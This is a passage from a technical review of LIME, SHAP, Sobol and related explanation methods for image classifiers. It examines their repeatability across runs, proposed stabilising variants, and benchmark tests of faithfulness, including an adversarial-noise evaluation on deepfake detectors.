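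Another measure in the same study, which compares the directions of edges in the two maps, gave high values. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to SLIC, whose superpixel borders stay in the same place whatever weights LIME gives the superpixels. Two maps can therefore look alike at a glance but differ in which regions they mark as important.

The different maps did about equally well on the insertion test, which adds pixels back in order of importance. ResNet-50's insertion score averaged 0.72, and the standard deviation between seeds was only 0.04 on a typical image. Perhaps the regions that swap ranks from run to run often carry similar evidence, like the cat's two eyes.

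Tan and colleagues found the worst agreement between runs. They explained ResNet-18's decisions on 100 photographs, using ten random seeds for each, and compared the top 20 superpixels from each run. Even with more than 2,000 masks, the average Jaccard index was about 0.4, so two runs shared about 11 of their 20 superpixels on average. Two random selections of 20 from 60 superpixels would share about seven. In one example, two runs with 16,384 masks each still had an index below 0.4.

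Sampling error alone can't easily explain such disagreement after 16,384 masks. The likely cause is a bad combination of settings. The researchers used straight-line (L2) distance between masks, as the original LIME paper did for images, but kept the kernel width of 0.25 from the software package, which uses cosine distance by default. Cosine distance never exceeds 1, whereas L2 distance grows with the number of hidden regions. By their formula, a mask hiding ten of 20 regions gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Hiding one more region cuts the weight by a factor of nine million, so the few masks in the sample that hide the fewest regions outweigh all the others combined. The ridge penalty then pushes the slopes towards zero.

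With the package's default cosine distance, a typical mask has a weight of about 0.5, so the result is weak evidence about LIME as most people run it. A better guide is a variant in the same paper that kept or removed each superpixel with nearly equal probability and weighted all masks equally. Its top-20 Jaccard index was 0.49 with 128 masks (about 13 of 20 superpixels shared) and 0.66 with 1,024 masks (about 16 of 20).

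### Does inpainting make LIME more or less repeatable?

Two studies of LIME-G, the version of LIME that fills hidden regions with a generative inpainter, reached opposite conclusions. Agarwal and Nguyen explained 1,000 photographs five times each, with 500 fresh masks per run. LIME-G's maps agreed more closely across runs than LIME's on all three measures. They tested 50 and 150 superpixels, and LIME-G's advantage on SSIM was about three times as large with 150.

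Lindl and colleagues explained 100 photographs ten times each with the superpixels held fixed, and compared the rankings of the ten strongest superpixels by Kendall's W. This is a measure of agreement among several rankings:

W = 12 × S ÷ [m² × (n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of runs and n the number of regions. To get S, we add up each region's ranks over all the runs, subtract the average total from each total, square the differences and sum them. W is 1 if every run gives the same order and 0 if the rank totals are all equal. For example, if one run ranks the cat's regions A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C, the rank totals are 3, 3 and 6, S is 6 and W is 0.75.

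| Method | Kendall's W | Equivalent average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.889 | 0.88 |
| LILI (newer inpainter) | 0.852 | 0.84 |
| LIME-G | 0.723 | 0.69 |

Both studies measured repeatability, so their results do conflict. The most likely reason is that they compared LIME-G with different versions of LIME. Agarwal and Nguyen's version filled hidden regions with grey, which made many of its scores uninformative. Lindl and colleagues' version used mean colours, which probably disturb the classifier less. Inpainting could therefore be more repeatable than grey but less repeatable than mean colours. Nobody has tested this directly, and the studies also differed in the classifier, the segmentation, the number of masks and the inpainting details.

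Lindl and colleagues suggest two reasons why inpainting could make maps less repeatable. LIME always fills a hidden superpixel with the same mean colour, but an inpainter's fill depends on which other superpixels the mask hides. They also enlarged the hidden regions by 5 pixels, so hiding one superpixel affected its neighbours. Both create interactions between regions, which raise s in the formula for the standard error.

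The result may also depend on the kind of photograph. Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME-G had its clearest advantage on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, while LIME was more repeatable mostly on birds and medium-sized objects.

### How much the settings matter

In the study by Bansal and colleagues, changing LIME's number of superpixels moved the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did. The researchers averaged scores over 1,735 images before comparing them, which reduced the chance variation by a factor of about 42. Averaging doesn't cancel the effect of a setting if it pushes most images' scores in the same direction. So for a single image, the number of superpixels probably still matters more than the seed, but by much less than 130 times.

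The same averaging can make the maps seem more consistent than they are. Two research groups could run LIME with different seeds and report nearly identical average scores, even though their maps of any particular photograph differ.

Occlusion involves no randomness, but its maps still change with the size of the square used to cover parts of the image. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a blank image and slid squares of different sizes over it. Squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because the network still recognised the ball around them. With a ball 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the square until it was larger than the ball. The right square size depends on the size of the object, which the method has no information about.

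A tiny change of setting can affect a test's result if the test has a sharp threshold. When the researchers made a 53-pixel square one pixel larger or smaller, ResNet-50's maps were almost identical, with an SSIM of 0.96. But localisation error, which counts a box as right or wrong depending on how much it overlaps the object, had an average of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Some of the differences between methods on such tests may depend on equally small changes of setting.

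The study also varied the blur radius in Fong and Vedaldi's mask-optimising method, though not in LIME, SHAP or Sobol. A larger radius made the maps more scattered on an ordinary ResNet but smoother on a version of the same network trained to resist small adversarial changes. SHAP and the Sobol method can also use blur, so with them too, a radius that works for one network may not suit another.

Tan and colleagues varied the colour LIME uses to replace hidden superpixels, trying black, white, red, blue, yellow and each superpixel's mean colour. Even with over 2,000 masks, the average Jaccard index for the top superpixel stayed below 0.7, so changing the colour often changed which region ranked as most important. Chance may account for part of this, because their LIME results varied so much between runs with the same settings.

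### What the remedies do and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to run LIME several times and average the slopes. Ten runs take ten times the computation and reduce the sampling error by a factor of about 3.2. Comparing the runs also shows which regions rank consistently. More elaborate methods are designed to produce a steadier map from fewer runs.

**Drawing masks near the full image.** GLIME, from Tan and colleagues, builds the kernel into the choice of masks. LIME draws many masks far from the original image and then gives them little weight. GLIME's binomial version draws masks in proportion to the weight they would have had, and counts them all equally. It shows each region with probability

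1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

where σ is the kernel width. With unlimited masks, the result is the same as LIME's, but no runs go to waste on masks that hardly count.

At σ = 0.25, this version had a nearly perfect top-20 Jaccard index of 0.998 with 1,024 masks, but this may be because the masks hid almost nothing. Under the formula, a region is hidden only about once in nine million draws. An image with 60 superpixels and 1,024 masks needs about 61,000 draws, so more than 99% of runs would contain only copies of the original photograph. If the software follows the formula, every slope in such a run is zero, and the runs agree without measuring any region's effect. At σ = 5, the index with the same number of masks was 0.66.

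Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of hiding regions, so it needs no replacement for them. Its index was about 0.91 with 1,024 masks at every width tested. But it measures how the score responds to noise, not how the score changes when a region disappears. If the noise is slight, it will also miss redundant regions such as the cat's two eyes, as LIME does with a very narrow kernel.

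In a user study, ten people rated from 1 to 5 how well explanations of correct predictions matched their intuition. GLIME averaged 3.37 and LIME 2.96. These ratings measure only how sensible a map looks.

**Spreading masks over all levels of visibility.** To avoid flat scores, Rashid and colleagues first draw a number q between 0 and 1 for each mask, and then show each region with probability q. Every number of visible regions, from none to all, is then equally likely. Because this changes how often each kind of mask appears, they multiply the weight of a mask that shows i of k regions by

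(k + 1) × C(k, i) ÷ 2^k

where C(k, i) is the number of masks that show exactly i regions. The correction restores the proportions that coin tosses would have given. The method takes the same number of classifier runs as LIME and only a few extra lines of code.

For the hyena image, the new masks produced a wide range of scores, and the averaged maps kept highlighting the same spot as the number of superpixels rose from 50 to 200. Across the 150 photographs, the scores covered more of the range, the slopes varied more, and average R² was higher.

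However, the correction leaves most of the nearly complete images with almost no influence on the slopes. With 50 superpixels, a mask that shows 25 gets a factor of 5.7, but one that shows 45 gets a factor of about one ten-millionth. If the scores scattered equally around the linear formula at every level of visibility, 1,000 stratified masks would estimate the slopes only about as precisely as 250 ordinary ones. With 200 superpixels, they would be equivalent to about 125 ordinary masks, which is fewer than the number of slopes.

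The exchange can still help when nearly all coin-toss masks score zero, because a few informative scores are more useful than many uninformative ones. But sampling error also makes slopes vary more, and having too few effective masks inflates R², so some of the improvement on both measures may be noise. The hyena example is better evidence, because averaging ten runs should have removed most of the noise there. The study did not compare the maps from separate runs, which would be a direct test.

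*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) sets the number of masks automatically, adding more until the order of the selected features is settled. It uses the version of LIME that selects features one at a time, each time taking the one most correlated with what the formula does not yet explain. Before accepting a feature, it compares the two strongest candidates and estimates whether their order would stay the same with a fresh sample of masks. The estimate relies on the central limit theorem, by which an average over many random samples is approximately normally distributed.

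If the answer is too uncertain, the program works out how many samples it would need:

new number = old number × (required z ÷ observed z)²

The z-value is the gap between the two candidates divided by its standard error. If 1,000 samples give z = 0.84 and the test requires 1.645, the program increases the sample to about 3,800 and starts again.

Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on tables of medical data and on hospital records over time, but not on images. For one tumour in a breast cancer data set, they compared the features selected in 20 runs. The Jaccard index for the top five features was 0.59 with LIME and 0.85 with S-LIME. On a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs, S-LIME raised the index for the top five from 0.26 to 1.0 for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for another.

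S-LIME can run for a long time when two features are almost equally important, because no number of samples is enough to rank them. It then stops at a limit, which was 10,000 samples in the cancer test and 100,000 in the sepsis test. For an image, each sample is a run of the classifier. S-LIME would use every sample allowed to rank the cat's two eyes, although neither ranks first. Reporting a tie would be more useful.

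Some methods use the training data. According to Zhou and colleagues, DLIME groups the training examples and fits its formula to those most like the one being explained, so it needs no random samples. But it needs access to the training data and works poorly if few training examples are similar to the one being explained. ALIME weights the samples by their distance in the internal features of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its inputs. In Tan and colleagues' tests with 1,024 masks, ALIME's top-20 index was 0.80 at a kernel width of 0.25 and 0.64 at a width of 5.

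### A map that never changes can still be wrong

A method can produce the same map on every run and still be wrong. Occlusion repeats exactly, but it always misses the eyes of the three-region cat. A LIME map would also repeat exactly if the ridge penalty were large enough to make every slope zero. A program that ignored the classifier and always highlighted the centre of the picture would be more repeatable than any method that uses random masks, and its maps might look convincing on photographs with a central subject.

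A method can be more repeatable than another and still be worse at finding the segments that change the classifier's decision. In the experiment on cat photographs, LIME was more repeatable than SHAP, at 68% against 60%. But when Vermeire and Martens removed the top segments from the picture, using the same number for both methods, the predicted class changed in 49% of cases for LIME and 62% for SHAP.

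Methods that make maps steadier can also hide real differences between classifiers. Bansal and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version trained to resist adversarial changes. The two networks' raw gradient maps had an average similarity (SSIM) of 0.24. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, made the ordinary network's maps up to 1.4 times as similar to the other network's gradients. Bansal and colleagues ran this check on gradient methods but not on stabilised versions of LIME. It would be easy to use those versions to explain two classifiers known to rely on different regions, and check whether the maps still differ.

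## Which method finds the regions that matter: the comparative tests

Besides repeatability, researchers test faithfulness, which is how well a map identifies the regions that affect the classifier's score. We can check a map of the three-region cat against the formula, but tests on a real network have to be indirect. Some change the regions that the map ranks highest and measure how the score changes. Others check whether the bright part of the map lies on the object.

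### Deletion and insertion curves

The two most common tests are deletion and insertion, which the comparison on scanned documents also used. Their usual versions come from Petsiuk and colleagues' paper on RISE. Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and insertion restores them in the same order. A good map gives a low average classifier score under deletion and a high one under insertion.

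The cat has three essentially different rankings. Removing or restoring whole regions gives these results:

| Ranking, most important first | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye, eye, ear | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Eye, ear, eye | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Ear, eye, eye | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

The ranking "eye, ear, eye" has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. Once one eye is visible, restoring the ear raises the classifier's score and restoring the second eye does not. But the classifier's score drops a lot only when both eyes are removed, so the best ranking for deletion puts them first. The best ranking therefore differs between the two tests, even when we know exactly how the classifier works.

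The last column shows the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which combines the two tests. Reversing a ranking changes only the sign of its SRG, so random rankings have an average SRG of zero.

All three measures depend only on how a map ranks the regions. A map that gave the eyes 0.9 each and the ear 0.01 would score the same as SHAP's 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so we cannot tell from these tests whether SHAP's shares or the Sobol indices are the right size.

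Deletion also needs something to replace the removed pixels, and that choice can decide which method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 photographs and 11 replacements, including noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed greatly with the replacement, both on the ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

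Picard and colleagues proved that the problem arises even with linear classifiers. Setting a pixel to zero changes a linear score by the pixel's weight times its value. RISE, occlusion and integrated gradients rank pixels by this product, so they get the best possible deletion score when the test replaces pixels with zeros. Adding noise instead changes the score by the weight times the noise, whatever the pixel's original value. The plain gradient, which for a linear classifier is just the weight, then gives the best maps. LIME and SHAP are similar to RISE, occlusion and integrated gradients, because their scores on a linear classifier are also weights times differences from the replacement. A deletion test that replaces pixels with grey therefore tends to favour methods that also use grey as the replacement.

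Insertion rankings changed much less, but possibly only because the test starts from a blank picture, so about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. About 80% of the deletion score came from images fairly close to the training data. Fel and colleagues had already preferred deletion for their main comparison because the first few pixels restored disproportionately affect the insertion score.

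SRG was proposed in the hope that its rankings would depend less on the replacement, but Picard and colleagues found that this did not entirely hold with more methods and replacements. They suggest using a replacement image optimised for each network to set the activations just before the output layer to zero. This image removed more information than the usual replacements for the same degree of strangeness, but making it requires access to the network's internals, which users of black-box methods don't have.

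### Pointing at the object

The pointing game counts how often the brightest pixel of a map falls inside a box drawn around the object. A stricter test uses the object's exact outline and calculates intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, which is the area shared by the outlined object and the bright part of the map divided by the total area they cover. If the bright part covers 100 grid cells, the object covers 80 and they share 60, they cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 cells in total, so the IoU is 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5. Since the size of the bright part depends on a threshold, Rashid and colleagues report both the best and the average IoU over all thresholds.

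These tests assume that the classifier uses the object, but the wolf classifier relied on snow instead. Fel and colleagues add that the tests don't work when the classifier is wrong, which is often when someone most wants an explanation.

The pointing game is also easy, so a score of 0.9 is much less impressive than it sounds. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran it in *Does Explainability Transfer?* on 1,000 photographs in which the box around the object filled 59% of the picture on average. A random point hit the box 61% of the time. Grad-CAM scored perfectly on three of the eight networks tested, but only 51% to 60% of the total weight of its maps for those networks lay inside the object's exact outline.

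### Attacking the top regions of a deepfake

A third approach is to try to change the classifier's decision by altering only the highest-ranked regions. Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues used this approach in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (2024) to compare LIME, SHAP, the Sobol method, RISE and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. They trained a network to recognise four types of manipulated face. For each type, they took ten frames from each of 127 videos, giving 1,270 images per type.

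They avoided the deletion test because earlier work by Gowrisankar and Thing had found that blanking or blurring parts of a face can distort a detector's answers, sometimes even making it more accurate. Their test has four steps:

1. SLIC divides the fake image into segments.
2. The map determines which one, two or three segments matter most.
3. An attack adds slight noise to those segments only, trying to make the detector answer "real".
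4. The researchers measure the detector's accuracy on the altered images.

Lower accuracy is better for the explanation, because it means that the attack could change the decision through the segments the map had picked.

The attack uses natural evolution strategies (NES), a search method that needs only the detector's scores. In each round, it adds and subtracts 40 patterns of random noise, one at a time, to estimate which changes would raise the score for "real". It then shifts each pixel value in the chosen segments by one brightness level out of 255. The search stops when the detector classifies the image as real or after 50 rounds, which can take about 4,000 runs of the detector.

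The methods had similar budgets, except for RISE:

| Method | Settings | Runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | SLIC with 50 requested segments | 2,000 |
| SHAP | 128-pixel blur | 2,000 |
| Sobol | 8 by 8 grid, 32 designs | 2,112 |
| RISE | Default settings | 4,000 |

After attacks on the top three segments, the detector's accuracy was:

| Method | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
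|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.924 |
| LIME | 0.245 | 0.484 | 0.559 | 0.197 |
| SHAP | 0.450 | 0.637 | 0.543 | 0.344 |
| Sobol | 0.490 | 0.512 | 0.574 | 0.313 |
| RISE | 0.686 | 0.622 | 0.734 | 0.513 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.571 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.432 |

LIME did best on three of the four types of fake, and SHAP narrowly beat it on FaceSwap. The largest gap was on DeepFakes, where the detector still recognised 49% of the fakes after attacks guided by the Sobol method but only 24.5% after attacks guided by LIME. A second measure, the average fall in the detector's output, gave similar results.

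When only the top segment was attacked, the methods' accuracies were much closer. On DeepFakes, accuracy was 0.735 for LIME, 0.750 for Sobol and 0.813 for SHAP. LIME's lead over Sobol was at most 0.042 on any type. Most of LIME's advantage therefore comes from the segments it ranks second and third.

The study doesn't report attacks on randomly chosen segments, so it doesn't show how much any method improves on chance. It also assumes that if slight noise in a segment changes the decision, the decision depended on that segment. This is plausible but not certain, because adversarial noise can easily change a score.

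### Does this test favour LIME?

The test ranks SLIC segments, which LIME scores directly. The other methods produce maps on different regions, so Tsigos and colleagues averaged each map over the pixels in each segment. The cells of an 8 by 8 grid are nearly as large as the segments, so one segment often includes parts of several cells. Averaging mixes those cells' values and can blur a difference the Sobol method found between them.

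Averaging causes a further problem for SHAP, whose pixel values are shares of a total. Suppose SHAP's values add up to 0.2 over a cheek segment of 2,000 pixels and 0.1 over an eye segment of 500 pixels. The averages per pixel are 0.0001 and 0.0002, so the test would attack the eye first, although the cheek's total is twice as large. LIME's slope describes the whole segment, so with the same totals LIME would rank the cheek first. A larger segment also gives the attack more pixels to change. Adding up SHAP's values over each segment would have made the comparison fairer.

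The choice of image to explain matters even more. In an earlier protocol, Gowrisankar and Thing explained the detector's decision on the real photograph, then attacked the corresponding regions of the fake made from it. Tsigos and colleagues explained the decision on the fake itself. They compared the two protocols on a random subset of 150 images per type, with these accuracies:

| Protocol and method | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
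|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the fake: LIME | 0.101 | 0.250 | 0.476 | 0.265 |
| Explain the fake: SHAP | 0.177 | 0.547 | 0.558 | 0.415 |
| Explain the fake: Sobol | 0.335 | 0.324 | 0.571 | 0.388 |
| Explain the real image: LIME | 0.367 | 0.473 | 0.599 | 0.299 |
| Explain the real image: SHAP | 0.247 | 0.378 | 0.537 | 0.286 |
| Explain the real image: Sobol | 0.222 | 0.331 | 0.517 | 0.354 |

Under the earlier protocol, Sobol came first on three types and SHAP on the fourth. LIME came last of the five methods on DeepFakes. With 150 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.03 to 0.04, so the order of SHAP and Sobol is uncertain. LIME's fall from first to last on DeepFakes, however, is too large to be due to chance.

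Tsigos and colleagues argue that their protocol is more useful because people want to know which parts of a fake image reveal that it is fake. A genuine photograph has no manipulated area for an explanation to find. This is a good reason to use their protocol for deepfakes, but it also means that LIME performed best on one kind of question about one detector. The researchers note a lack of evidence that results for one deepfake detector also hold for another.

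### Replacing regions with an adversarial copy

Three of the five researchers then tried to improve the explanations by changing what fills the hidden regions. *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* first attacks the whole fake image with NES until the detector classifies it as real or 80 rounds have passed, which produces a copy that looks almost the same as the original. LIME, SHAP, Sobol and RISE then fill each hidden region with the matching part of this copy instead of a blur or a flat colour. Because the perturbed images still look like ordinary faces, the researchers expect the detector to respond to them more normally.

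The same test with the top three segments gave these accuracies, before and after the change:

| Method | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.245 → 0.205 | 0.484 → 0.392 | 0.559 → 0.378 | 0.197 → 0.056 |
| SHAP | 0.450 → 0.249 | 0.637 → 0.482 | 0.543 → 0.430 | 0.344 → 0.129 |
| Sobol | 0.490 → 0.383 | 0.512 → 0.555 | 0.574 → 0.506 | 0.313 → 0.152 |
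| RISE | 0.686 → 0.618 | 0.622 → 0.784 | 0.734 → 0.830 | 0.513 → 0.322 |

With the adversarial copy in place of the original replacements, LIME and SHAP improved on all four types, whether the attack covered one, two or three segments. Sobol got worse on Face2Face, and RISE got worse on both Face2Face and FaceSwap. The ranking of SHAP and Sobol also changed, even though their formulas stayed the same. Sobol beat SHAP on Face2Face and NeuralTextures with the original replacements, but SHAP beat Sobol on all four types with the adversarial copy.

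The explainer now uses the same kind of attack as the test, which may give it an unfair advantage. The paper argues that the two attacks don't overlap, because the explainer's attack changes the whole image and the test's attack changes only the top segments. This is only partly convincing, because both attacks use the same algorithm on the same detector, with the same step size and noise settings, and both aim for the answer "real". The explainer finds the segments where the attack's noise has the most effect, and the test gives a better score for choosing such segments. Similarly, a deletion test with grey squares favours explainers that also use grey. The improvement may still be real, but a test with a different kind of change would be stronger evidence.

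The new replacement also takes time. An explanation with LIME went from 4.4 to 20.8 seconds, SHAP from 2.6 to 18.7 and Sobol from 0.4 to 16.9. (The paper lists only 17 "inferences" for the original Sobol method. This is probably a count of batches, since 2,112 images fill 17 batches of 128.)

### The Sobol benchmark on photographs

In their 2021 paper, Fel and colleagues tested the Sobol method on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. They used deletion with grey as the replacement:

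| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol, total index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Sobol, signed | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.141 |
| Sobol, first-order index | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.143 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

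The total index beat RISE on all four networks by small margins, between 0.006 and 0.015, using about half as many runs as RISE's 8,000. Both methods fade regions towards a constant colour, so the grey in the test shouldn't favour one much over the other. Integrated gradients, which requires access to the network's gradients, did better on three of the four networks.

The first-order index did much worse than the total index, and on two networks it was worse than a random order. This supports the claim that interactions between regions matter, though 32 masks also don't estimate the two indices equally precisely. Occlusion's results are harder to explain, because it did far worse than random on every network but slightly better than random in Agarwal and Nguyen's tests on ImageNet. Redundant regions can mislead occlusion, but a gap this large may also be due to a problem with the set-up.

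With ResNet50V2, the Sobol method beat RISE's deletion score of 0.127 with half its usual number of runs. Its score fell from 0.151 with 492 runs (only four masks per set) to 0.140 with 984 and 0.123 with 1,968. Using more than about 2,500 runs made almost no difference.

Fel and colleagues also compared maps made with fewer runs to a map from 10,000 runs of the same method. Between 1,000 and 7,000 runs, the rank correlation with that map rose from 0.8 to 0.97 for Sobol and from 0.65 to 0.73 for RISE. Some of Sobol's advantage may come from reusing masks. An unscrambled sequence always starts with the same values, so a map from 7,000 runs would share most of its masks with the map from 10,000.

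In the pointing game on the PASCAL VOC photographs, with ResNet-50, Sobol hit the object 89.6% of the time, compared with 86.4% for RISE and 69.6% for always pointing at the centre of the picture. On COCO, whose pictures are harder, the figures were 57.3%, 54.7% and 27.8%, respectively. The signed version of Sobol did better than the unsigned one in three of the four combinations of data set and network, but worse with ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC. These results only partly support the paper's advice to use signs for pictures with several objects.

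The benchmark shows that Sobol is at least as good as RISE on these tests, but it does not include LIME or SHAP, so it offers no direct comparison with them.

### SHAP and LIME in the ShapBPT benchmark

Rashid and colleagues compared their method, ShapBPT, with SHAP's rectangles, LIME and several gradient methods on seven tasks. They did not include the Sobol method. They tested each of the three black-box methods with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs.

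| Task | Images | Model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 574 | ResNet-50 |
| ImageNet photographs | 574 | Artificial linear classifier |
| ImageNet photographs | 621 | Swin transformer |
| Object detection (COCO) | 274 | YOLO11s |
| Facial features (CelebA) | 400 | Convolutional network |
| Defects in hazelnuts (MVTec) | 280 | Image-reconstruction network |
| ImageNet photographs | 593 | Vision transformer (ViT-Base) |

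The comparison used insertion and deletion curves and the two IoU scores. ShapBPT did better than SHAP's rectangles on most of these measures, and its maps from only 100 runs beat those of most competing methods. On the first task, though, the rectangles had a slightly better insertion score. The researchers computed the curves by hiding pixels the same way ShapBPT and SHAP do when calculating their shares, which may have given both an advantage over methods that don't hide anything.

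The second task is unusual because the right answer is known. Its artificial classifier returns the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible:

score = visible pixels of the object ÷ all pixels of the object

A perfect map would therefore match the outline exactly. ShapBPT beat SHAP's rectangles at every budget, and the rectangles needed many more runs to reach similar results. Rashid and colleagues call this test fully unbiased, and it does remove any doubt about what the classifier uses. But a classifier that responds only to the object's outline is the ideal case for regions that follow outlines. The classifier also has no interactions between regions, so the test cannot measure how well a method handles redundant evidence such as the cat's two eyes.

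The settings for the hazelnut task may have been unfair to LIME. According to the appendix, LIME used as many segments as runs (100, 500 and 1,000), which would leave it with more numbers to estimate than scores to estimate them from. The description of the example pictures instead gives 100 segments for 500 runs, which would be reasonable.

In the user study from the same paper, the average ranks were 1.79 for ShapBPT, 2.41 for Grad-CAM, 2.56 for LIME and 3.24 for SHAP's rectangles, which came last in 38 of the 80 rankings. ShapBPT's lead over the rectangles was clearly significant (p = 0.00008), but its leads over Grad-CAM and LIME missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.079 and 0.092). The participants, graduate students with a background in machine learning, said they liked the crisp, uncluttered maps.

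### Do the rankings hold for vision transformers?

Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods, including LIME and RISE but not Kernel SHAP or Sobol, on a ResNet-50 and seven transformer-type networks. The results of the pointing game for five of the networks were:

| Network | LIME | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Swin-B | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.80 | 0.70 |
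| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

LIME beat RISE on six of the eight networks, tied on one and lost on EfficientViT-B1. A random point scores 0.61, so RISE was only slightly better than chance on Swin-B. The stricter measure based on exact outlines would be more informative, but the study calculated it only for methods that use the network's internals.

LIME's maps also changed much more than RISE's when the researchers altered the image slightly. On a measure where lower is more stable, LIME scored between 1.27 and 3.18 and RISE between 0.19 and 0.44. The researchers took the absolute value of every map, which may have affected LIME in all these tests, because a superpixel that strongly counts against the class would look as important as one that counts for it.

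The methods rank differently on different networks. In the pointing game, the rank correlation between two networks averaged 0.35, where unrelated rankings would average zero. Between ResNet-50 and the transformer EfficientViT-B2, it was only 0.17. A benchmark run on ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence about which method to use for a transformer.

RISE looks better in other tests. *Less is More* (2025) calls it a strong baseline for vision transformers, though the paper's own method improved on RISE's deletion score by 48.9% on ViT-L and 56.4% on Swin-L, and on its insertion score by 19.9% and 34.9%. The new method also beat HSIC, the successor to Sobol, by 34.5% on deletion and 47.0% on insertion. It was built to select a small set of regions that is enough for the decision, which is close to what the insertion test rewards, so its good insertion scores partly reflect its design.

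None of these comparisons uses medical scans. A tumour may occupy a tiny part of a scan, while the object in a typical ImageNet photograph fills much of the frame, so the method that works best on photographs may not work best on scans.

### Which part of the method makes the difference?

Most comparisons test each method as a whole, with its own regions, masks and formula. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, instead tested more than 300 combinations of these parts. They explained the decisions of three convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which took nearly a billion runs.

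The tests divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid or about 49 SLIC superpixels. They compared several formulas, including those of LIME, SHAP and RISE, but not Sobol indices. The edges of every hidden region were softened to blend it into the rest of the image. Some maps gave all pixels in a region the same value, while others smoothed the borders by giving each pixel a weighted average of the values of nearby regions.

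They also compared two ways of choosing masks. One tosses a coin for each region. The other, which they call entropic sampling and which resembles Kernel SHAP's default, starts with the masks that show or hide the fewest regions. They measured quality by SRG, here in percent:

| Masks | Number of masks | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| Coin toss | 400 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
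| Coin toss | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| Entropic | 400 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
| Entropic | 4,000 or 8,000 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 17.8 |

At the largest budget, switching from entropic to coin-toss masks raised LIME's score by 7.6 points, while the three formulas differed by less than 2 points when they used the same masks. Even the SHAP formula did better with coin-toss masks. With 49 regions, a set of 4,000 entropic masks has none that shows between 4 and 45 regions, so these masks rarely reveal what happens when a large part of an object disappears. The SRG test removes pixels in steps of about a tenth of the image, so many of its pictures are missing roughly half of their content, like images covered by coin-toss masks. This resemblance may account for part of the coin-toss masks' advantage.

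LIME and SHAP did badly with 50 masks generated by coin toss because they had to estimate 49 slopes and a constant from only 50 scores. RISE only averages scores, so it still produced a useful ranking of the regions.

The division into regions also mattered. Averaged over all kinds and numbers of masks, the scores were:

| Regions | Map | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | One value per region | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
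| Grid | Smoothed | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | One value per region | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC | Smoothed | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

(The grid rows use the same type of soft edges as SLIC.) Changing from the grid to SLIC raised LIME's unsmoothed score by 2.4 points, and smoothing the grid map raised the score by 1.8. Using RISE's formula instead of LIME's raised the score by 0.6 to 1 point. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that the formula, which papers usually present as the main contribution, has little effect compared with the other choices.

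This conclusion partly follows from the mathematics. The study's version of LIME weights all masks equally, so with enough coin-toss masks it gives the same ranking as RISE, and the scores of 25.8 and 25.6 were almost certain to be close. The SHAP formula also differs slightly from Kernel SHAP. As printed, it multiplies the scores and masks by the kernel weight but not the constant, so it does not give the usual weighted fit. The result may not extend to the total Sobol index, which can differ from a LIME slope much more than these formulas differ from one another, as the wink detector example showed.

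The study is still a reason to suspect that LIME's lead on deepfakes owes more to its superpixels than to its linear formula. In that comparison, LIME used SLIC superpixels, SHAP used rectangles and Sobol used square cells, and each method also used different masks and replaced the masked regions differently. To test this, someone could run Kernel SHAP and the Sobol method on LIME's superpixels, with the same replacement and budget, and repeat the attack.
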